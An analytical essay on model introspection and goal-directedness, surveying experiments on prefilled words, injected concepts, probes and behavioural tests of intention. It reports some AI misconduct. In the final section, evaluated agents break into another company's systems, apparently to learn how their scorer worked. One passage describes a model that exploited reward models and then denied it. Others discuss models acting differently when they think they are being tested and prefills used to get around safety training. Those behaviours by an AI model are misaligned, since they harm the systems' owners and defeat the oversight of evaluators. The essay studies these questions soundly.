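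Lindsey compared nine released Claude models, all of which Anthropic has since superseded. The rate at which models disowned words dropped most for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the others showed a smaller drop. The paper shows these rates in a chart but doesn't give the numbers. For each model, it reports the largest drop across many layers and five strengths of the vector. Each combination had only 50 trials, so the largest drop will somewhat overstate the effect, and the small drops are weak evidence that the other models have the ability at all.

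### Checking a plan or judging the fit

Suppose a woman finds "bread" on her shopping list and a friend asks whether she meant to write it. She may remember deciding to buy bread, or she may notice that there is none in the kitchen and conclude that she must have meant to write it. If the friend wrote the word himself after spending the morning talking to her about baking, she might well say yes for either reason.

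On one reading of Lindsey's experiment, the model does something like remembering. The text is the same with or without the added vector, so the change in the model's answer must come from its earlier activations. Their content matters, because only the vector for the prefilled word changes the answer. Lindsey suggests that an attention mechanism could compare the prefilled word with the model's earlier prediction of the next token, which would have determined the word had the model written it. Such a check would be useful to a chat model, because people often use prefilled text to get around its safety training.

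On the other reading, the model only judges whether "bread" fits the state it was in, and makes up the rest. Lindsey himself says the model's reasons are confabulated. When the model accepts the word, it explains how the sentence brought the word to mind, although the sentence did not. In one case it began such an explanation, acknowledged that it was bizarre and withdrew the claim.

The wording of the task makes these readings hard to separate. The model has to name the word it is thinking about, so a word active in the model is the correct answer. "I had bread in mind" and "I meant to say bread" are then both true or both false, even though the first doesn't require a plan.

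A companion experiment suggests that the model doesn't check a prefilled word against a finished plan to say it. Lindsey used the same opening prompt but let Opus 4.1 write its own answer while he added the vector. The model was best at naming the added concept, while still being able to copy the sentence, when he added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the layers. But adding a vector at that layer did not get the model to accept a prefilled word, which worked best just past halfway. If the model were comparing "bread" with its plan for what to say, a change that leads it to say "bread" should also lead it to accept "bread". The comparison may instead use information from the middle layers, which a change at a later layer can't affect. In that case, it uses something that comes before the final choice of a word, such as an association with the sentence.

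Another of Lindsey's experiments could be adapted to separate the two readings. He told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The concept was active while they wrote, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the output. Someone could prefill "aquariums" while the concept was active, then ask whether the model had meant to write it. If the model answered yes, its answers would seem to depend on whichever concepts are active. If it answered no, that would be evidence that it can distinguish a word it planned to write from one it was only representing.

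It would also help to put the odd word in the user's message. A reader can often spot a slip in someone else's writing because the word doesn't fit what came before. If adding "bread" to the activations also made the model more likely to answer that the user had meant to type "bread", the model would be using a general test of fit, and its answer about itself wouldn't depend specifically on access to its own intentions. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie such states to their own character rather than to the other people in a conversation.

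### Prefilled answers without altered activations

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise prefilled text when nobody has altered their activations. They first found harmless preferences that a model expresses consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a whole earlier turn. Finally, they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

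Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. Other ways of asking raised the rate considerably, up to 95% for inserted reasoning. Models therefore have some ability to recognise such text, but whether they disowned it depended mainly on a mismatch in style, which is not the cue a check on plans would use. An outsider who knew the model's writing could reach the same conclusion from style alone. The test in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) even instructs the model to look for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing it wouldn't naturally choose. Lindsey's design has the advantage of using single words, which leave little room for style.

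Whether a model went back to its usual choice depended mainly on preference. After an insertion in its reasoning or in an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 25% to 28% of trials while saying that all the text was its own. When the insertion was at the start of its answer, it more often did the reverse, saying the text was not its own but still going along with it in 28% of trials. Across models, the ability to return to the usual choice and the ability to recognize inserted text were almost uncorrelated (0.08). So a preference can influence what a model writes next without affecting its report about what it wrote before.

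*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, introduces a method for listing the words that a model's activations dispose it to produce, now or later. When researchers prefilled a model's answer against its preferences, the list included "but". This suggests that the model registers a disagreement with the text. It doesn't show that the model represents the text as someone else's, since people also think "but" about things they have just said.

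A model's answers about whether it wrote an output can also depend on things other than authorship. On software repair tasks, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

### Detecting an injected thought

Critics have paid more attention to another experiment in Lindsey's paper. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. Then he asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before naming the concept, so that it can't have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection,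 the released models never reported one.

In many of the failed trials, the injected concept influenced the model's output even though the model did not report detecting it. With "ocean" injected, one model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that on these trials "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are always true together, so a model that detected only the unusualness would do just as well. The researchers therefore added trials in which nobody altered the activations and the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with olives". They used openly available models because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of the trials that had one and on 48.5% of those that had only the prompt.

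The researchers also gave the models a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt. This weakens the defense that reporting an injected thought is an understandable mistake because a prompt about olives does put olives into the model's activations. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injections" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time. It could detect that something had happened but could barely distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. The researchers conclude only that this test doesn't demonstrate introspection, not that models lack it.

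Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect injections but doubt that they can identify what was injected. They tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At its best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If it had partial access to the content, we would expect some of the wrong guesses to be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

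The correct guesses also came later. At one layer they appeared about 43 words into the answer, compared with about 12 for "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, the model still detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first registers an anomaly and then guesses at its content, with the continuing injection pushing it towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up an explanation.

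Even the detection is less reliable than it looks, because injections also make Qwen more likely to answer yes to absurd questions. At one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a bias towards yes explains only part of the result.

### Which criticisms apply to the prefill experiment

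A general bias is unlikely to explain the result of the prefill experiment, because adding an unrelated word didn't have the same effect as adding the matching one.

The same comparison shows that the model's answer depends on which concept is active, which seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion. But the prefill task is easier, because the word "bread" is already in the text and the model only has to match it against its earlier state. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the injected concept, such as "Bread," so the model no longer had to retrieve the word from its activations. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the rate of detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. A model might therefore pass Lindsey's prefill test and still be unable to report what it had been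 planning to say if nobody supplied the word.

The objection about prompts applies in full, since *Can LLMs Introspect?* did not test the prefill case. If the model accepted "bread" as readily after a long discussion of baking as it does after an injection, it might be remembering that it was about to say "bread", or judging that the word suits the conversation. Even if the model does compare the word with a stored prediction, the comparison need not involve a second-order representation, because a mechanism that measures how surprising a word is could make it.

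When the model answers that it meant to say "bread", it is wrong about where the word came from, because Lindsey wrote it. This problem doesn't arise for injection detection. At most, the model is right that "bread" was active beforehand. If researchers can reverse a report by changing an earlier state, that is good evidence that the report depends on that state, but much weaker evidence that the state was an intention.

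### Predicting an output from the activations

Researchers can also predict a model's output directly from its activations, without using its reports. Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to do this in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. Despite the title, the predictions in these experiments come from the probes, not the models.

Ashok and May asked Llama 3.1 8B whether cells called osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. The model wrote an explanation and then chose "resorb". For questions like this one, they recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe on them to predict the final choice. On one set of science questions, the probe was right 88% of the time. They then used the probe's prediction only when its confidence was high, and otherwise let the model write out its explanation.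 Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The probes also predicted whether a model would refuse a request. On a set of malicious and harmless prompts, they made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. They did somewhat worse when the output was long, and they couldn't predict whether an answer would be correct.

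A probe that predicts refusals may be detecting that the request is malicious, not that the model has already decided to refuse. Information about the request would be present even if the model had not yet settled on a response. Similarly, a weather forecaster who sees dark clouds can predict that people will carry umbrellas before any of them has thought about it. Ashok and May found that probes did little better than chance on tokens from the first quarter of a question and improved sharply at the end. We would expect this if the model decides once it has the whole question, but also if the probe needs the whole question to classify it.

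Some predictable behaviour is clearly unplanned. Ashok and May's probes sometimes predicted that a model would fail to produce the format it had been asked for, such as exactly three bullet points. There is no reason to think the model was trying to fail, any more than a tennis player who expects to double-fault is trying to.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) offers an even clearer case, in which language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. In two of the three models tested, Apertus and Llama, probes gave a warning before most of these loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. That is more than ten times as far ahead as the plan for a rhyme, yet a loop is a malfunction, not a plan. In the third model, Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the loops but found no clear signal beforehand. How far ahead an output can be predicted is therefore weak evidence of whether the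 model is aiming at it.

The rhyme experiments provide better evidence of a plan because the researchers changed the model's internal state and the line changed with it. However, a change in output alone does not establish a plan. If someone altered a model's activations so that it classified a malicious request as harmless, the model would probably comply, but only because it had misclassified the request. In the rhyme experiments, the earlier words also changed to prepare for the new ending. To find a plan behind a refusal or a piece of business advice, researchers would need similar evidence, such as showing that changing the intended conclusion also changes the arguments leading up to it.

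## What behaviour and internal measurement can establish about goals

A model's accurate predictions of its own outputs don't show that it has a goal, so anyone who claims that it has one needs other evidence. The evidence needed depends on what it takes to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave one of the least demanding accounts of what it takes.

### The intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without knowing how it works. She assumes that it is trying to win and knows where the pieces are, then asks what such a player would do next. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as a level of explanation that people use when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or design. On Dennett's view, a system has goals and beliefs if this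 approach reliably predicts its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

This view makes two premises of the four-step argument easier to satisfy. The kind premise no longer requires any particular state inside the model. The time premise requires only that the right pattern of behaviour exists and can be predicted, even if the model isn't currently showing it.

Dennett's test for goals is whether attributing them to the model predicts its behaviour. A model's accurate forecasts of its own outputs don't show that it passes this test, because a forecast can succeed without attributing any goals. A model that computes "Fuji" and correctly forecasts that the second letter of its answer will be "u" is more like an astronomer who predicts an eclipse without attributing goals to the moon.

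On this view, it also doesn't matter who makes the prediction. If the hypothesis that a model is trying to make money correctly predicts its advice in many untried situations, then the model has that goal, whether the prediction came from the model itself, another model or a person. The access premise is therefore irrelevant. The model's forecast about itself is just more behaviour for an observer to explain. If the model forecasts that it would never cut corners and then does, the observer might conclude that it also has the goal of appearing scrupulous, or that it is badly informed about itself.

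### Representations and stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein use the term "interpretationism" for views like Dennett's. They compare it with representationalism, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske's view that a belief or desire must be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They argue that language models have internal representations. One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

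A model could represent the board without wanting to win, though. Both views also require behaviour stable enough to count as promoting a goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have that. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test the code, and try something else when a plan fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

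They think the most serious threat is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies, and both create problems for anyone who relies on self-prediction.

One reply is that each conversation contains a separate agent with its own goals. For example, an agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win, while an agent writing a poem in another has no interest in chess. If that is right, a model that forecasts in one conversation what it would choose in another is predicting a different agent's choice. The forecast's accuracy would then reveal nothing about the goals of the agent that made it.

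The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and that models don't always say what they believe. If so, a model's statements about its goals might also be attempts to please, and researchers couldn't assume they were true.

### Securing the outcome in advance

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that researchers can test on behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would have removed its reason for acting as it did. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming regardless. Destroying the car is a side effect, since he would still want to start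 the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

To put this in symbols, let π be what the agent does and π̂ something else it could have done. Let *U* be the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is by its own standards, and let E stand for the expected value. The agent intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if, for some alternative π̂,

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π],

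and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where they give the agent a reason to act. For example, an app that recommends addictive videos to increase viewing time doesn't intend the viewing time it gets when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running, because it would have got that anyway.

Suppose the manager who plans to charge for software updates values the income at 100 and the complaints she expects at −10. Free updates would bring neither.

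| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Value of charging | Value of free updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 |
| Income | 90 | 100 |
| Complaints | 90 | −10 |
| Income and complaints | 90 | 90 |

If the income is guaranteed either way, free updates are worth 100 to her and charging is worth 90. She no longer has a reason to charge, so the income was intended. If only the complaints are guaranteed, free updates are worth −10 and she still has a reason to charge, so the complaints were a side effect. Guaranteeing both also makes free updates as good as charging, but the requirement that no smaller set be enough excludes the complaints, because guaranteeing the income alone is enough.

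The manager's forecasts wouldn't separate the two, since she can predict both with equal confidence.

Testing one outcome at a time can miss an intention when an agent has several reasons. Suppose a donation costs Alice 50, and she values helping people, looking good to her friends and getting a tax deduction at 40 each, so donating is worth 70 to her. If one of these benefits is guaranteed whether or not she donates, keeping her money is worth 40. She still donates, and an observer might conclude that none of the benefits was her reason. If any two are guaranteed, keeping her money is worth 80 and she has no reason to donate. Ward and colleagues' definition therefore counts all three as intended, though they admit that checking every combination of outcomes is impractical for a real system.

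### Applying the test to language models

Researchers don't know what a language model values, if it values anything, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of the test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best by its own standards, however its circumstances change, and chooses an action only when that action is strictly better than the alternative. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

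In one demonstration, a user told GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer in order to get him medical help.

Another demonstration shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 was given French instructions for making an explosive and translated them into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, which he named, GPT-4 refused. The added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. A change in behaviour is evidence about whether a model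 intended an outcome only if the researcher, in guaranteeing that outcome, changed nothing else that affects the model's behaviour.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) turns the test into 669 multiple-choice questions. For example, a user is struggling to save money, and the model must choose between two helpful suggestions, two unhelpful ones and a neutral one. If it suggests making a budget, it gets the question again with the added detail that the user has already made one. The model passes if it then switches to the other helpful suggestion, such as cutting inessential purchases. A looser rule, used in an appendix, also accepts a switch to the neutral option. A model choosing at random would pass 8% of the time under the stricter rule and 16% under the looser one.

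GPT-4 passed 92% of the questions about being helpful and 93% of those about being harmless. Claude 3 Opus scored 85% and 84%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16% and 19%, but this rose to 71% and 87% when the prompt included two worked examples. These models are old, so the scores are more useful for judging the test than for judging current systems. The examples showed GPT-3.5 the whole exchange with the desired answers, so it may have copied the pattern of switching. GPT-4 did well without examples, but a model could do so without aiming to improve anyone's finances if it had learned only to avoid redundant advice, such as recommending a budget to someone who has just said that she has one.

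The same researchers tested whether models would use unethical means to reach a goal. In one of 915 scenarios, the model has to help a user get a better job, and the unethical option is to spread rumours about her superior. To count as intending to get her a better job, a model had to choose the ordinary option when other jobs were available and the rumours when the superior's job was the only suitable one. GPT-4 did so 27% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 38%, while random choices would have scored 25%. These low scores don't show that the models weren't trying to help the user, because someone can want a friend to get a job and still refuse to spread rumours for her.

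### Telling a goal from a fixed response

To find out whether a model is pursuing a result or just repeating a response, a researcher can guarantee the result, block the usual means of reaching it, or change the incentive. The table applies these tests to a model that recommends charging for software updates.

| Test | What the prompt now says | A model trying to raise income | A model with a fixed response | What the first model's answer suggests |
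|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual means | The law forbids charging for updates | Proposes another source of income | Still recommends charging, or has nothing to propose | Several different actions serve the same result |
| Change the incentive | Charging would reduce total income | Recommends free updates | Still recommends charging | The recommendation depends on its expected effect |
| Guarantee the outcome | Income will be the same either way | Has no reason to prefer charging | Still recommends charging | That particular effect was the reason |

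The last test requires the income to stay the same whatever the company does. An investor's promise of a large sum to the company wouldn't be enough, because a model trying to raise income would pursue the payments for updates as well as the investor's money.

Passing these tests is still not conclusive. Human advisers respond to laws and incentives, so a model that gives the most common advice will often respond to them too, as the simulator in the earlier four-systems example would. Questions are more informative when common advice would fail to raise income and the model has enough information to predict this. The researcher should also vary the wording and the model's role.

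Ward and colleagues describe a case in which such a change clearly distinguished two agents' goals. In the video game CoinRun, a player crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with the coin in varied places, went to the coin wherever it was. On the original levels, both agents ran to the right and reached the coin. If they had been able to predict those movements, both could have been perfectly accurate, though only one was pursuing coins.

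Behaviour can also reveal a goal that a model denies. For example, the model described earlier kept exploiting reward models after it had learned to deny doing so.

### Why many goals fit the same conduct

Before anyone moved the coin, a goal of reaching coins and a goal of reaching the end of the level explained the first CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well. Moving the coin ruled out the goal of reaching coins. Other goals were still possible, such as moving right for as long as possible, and each would need its own test.

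Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this problem has no general solution. They criticise a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues developed from Dennett's idea. On this measure, an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it is pursuing that goal. For example, a mouse that always turns towards the cheese in a maze is more strongly directed at cheese than one that wanders at random.

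But the first mouse's exact goal is still unclear. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or to keep it from another mouse. Researchers could tell some of these goals apart by replacing the cheese with bread or by feeding the mouse first. However, each possible goal has more specific versions, and no finite series of tests can tell them all apart. Similarly, a model that recommends charging for updates might be trying to raise this year's income, to raise the company's value, or to please a user who seems to want more money.

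The measure can also fail when the agent can't affect the result. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so its search looks the same as random wandering. Other agents complicate matters further, because a mouse competing with another for the cheese may move away from it as a bluff. To interpret that move, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

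Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't remove the difficulty, because different systems may implement the same goal in very different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the environment. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow might represent yellow things but not cheese. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

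They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a chosen model of agents and goals fits the system. They are open to using such measures as practical heuristics, but would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations than try to identify goals inside the agents.

Their argument is strongest against the idea that each system has one exactly specified goal. It is less convincing against claims that leave the details open. A researcher who can't tell whether a mouse wants cheddar or cheese in general may still be able to establish that it is looking for food and not water. For many purposes this would be enough. For example, a developer who learned that a model was trying to escape supervision wouldn't need to know precisely which form of freedom was its goal.

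The experiment on weights also has limited relevance to research on language models. It compared the weights of many separately trained networks, which can represent the same thing in different ways. Most of the probes described so far compare a single model's activations across situations, and a representation is more likely to stay the same within one model.

### Decoding a map and a plan

Experiments can at least narrow down a model's possible goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. But the result assumes an agent that sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and an experimenter who can design its environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet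 these conditions. A model may fail to reach a goal because it has misunderstood its surroundings, and its behaviour alone won't show this, so they also examined the model's activations.

GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, moving one step at a time. It could see the whole grid as text. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but on the most maze-like grids only 66.6% of its moves were on a shortest route. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's success didn't depend on a habit such as moving to the right.

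When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. It's hard to say whether the model briefly had the goal of getting the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress the association. One could test whether it had that goal by putting the key further away, since a model that wanted the key should accept a longer detour to get it.

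Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded before the model began to reason in writing. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located walls poorly, but its estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues could then test whether a bad move was a sensible response to a mistaken map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the failures came from inaccurate representations and not from a lack of direction towards the goal. This is plausible, but any mistaken map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real grid also explained slightly more of the model's moves overall than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), which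 suggests the probe was missing some of what the model knew.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model reasoned, up from 41.5% before it reasoned. Longer sequences were easier to decode from the activations recorded before reasoning, but still difficult. The decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

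Random guessing is a weak baseline here. If the goal is far to the right of the model on an open grid, anyone who knows roughly where both are has a good chance of being correct by guessing "right" for the next five moves. The decoder may have found this information about position rather than a plan. A fairer baseline would be a guesser who has the same approximate information.

Representing the goal square is also different from having the goal of reaching it. The model represents walls too, and it isn't trying to reach those. To show that the model was using the map and the plan to choose its moves, Arghal and colleagues would have to change them and see its moves change accordingly, as happened with the rhymes. In preliminary tests, they changed the model's moves only by replacing activations in all layers at once, which may do little more than show the model a different grid. They say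 that establishing a causal link remains an open challenge.

The study is still better evidence of a present goal than a correct forecast would be. The model adapts its route to new grids and uses a key as a means to an end, and its activations during the task contain information about the goal's position. But the goal came from the prompt, so these results don't show whether the model has goals that nobody gave it.

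### When the model interprets the test

In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, Gemini's behaviour varied with how it interpreted the scenario, so an unethical choice doesn't by itself show that the model wanted the result.

Ward and colleagues take an example from the philosophical literature that helps show why the interpretation matters. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he nervously loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An agent's intentions depend on how it interprets its situation. If Gemini treats a scenario as a puzzle without real victims, its choice of the harmful option is weak evidence that it would intend to harm real people.

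A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is being tested isn't necessarily safe, since it might mistake a real situation for a test. Good behaviour in a contrived test isn't strong evidence of good aims either, because the model might behave well only when it recognises the test. Researchers could make scenarios more realistic, or use probes to check whether the model represents a scenario as artificial, and then compare its choices when it does and when it doesn't.

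The same problem affects forecasts. A question that begins "suppose you were asked" is obviously hypothetical. A model might correctly forecast what it would do in an artificial test, but that forecast could still be a poor guide to what it would do in a situation it took to be real.

### Inferring a motive after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported in August that the agents' main motivation seemed to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

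Either motive could explain the break-in, so investigators need to look at details such as which files an agent opens first, what it copies, and whether it stops once it has found out how the scoring works. The text that an agent writes as it works is also useful evidence. This text is a kind of self-report, but unlike a forecast, it comes from the same context as the action, and the agent can use it to choose its next step. It may still be incomplete or misleading, so investigators have to check it against what the agent did.

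The two motives may also be compatible. Knowing how a scorer works helps an agent get a high score, and so does having the answers. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer only as a means to a high score, then by Ward and colleagues' definition they intended both the understanding and the score. METR's conclusion could be right about the agents' immediate aim and still leave open whether they had a further one.

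Researchers could investigate this by repeating the evaluation in a sealed simulation. They could give one group of agents a full description of the scorer, give a second group the answers, and guarantee a third group a perfect score whatever they did. If agents with the description no longer tried to break in, that would support METR's explanation. If only the agents guaranteed a perfect score stopped trying, the score would be a better candidate for their goal. However, the agents would have to believe the guarantee, and they might treat an evaluation with such an odd rule as a different kind of test.
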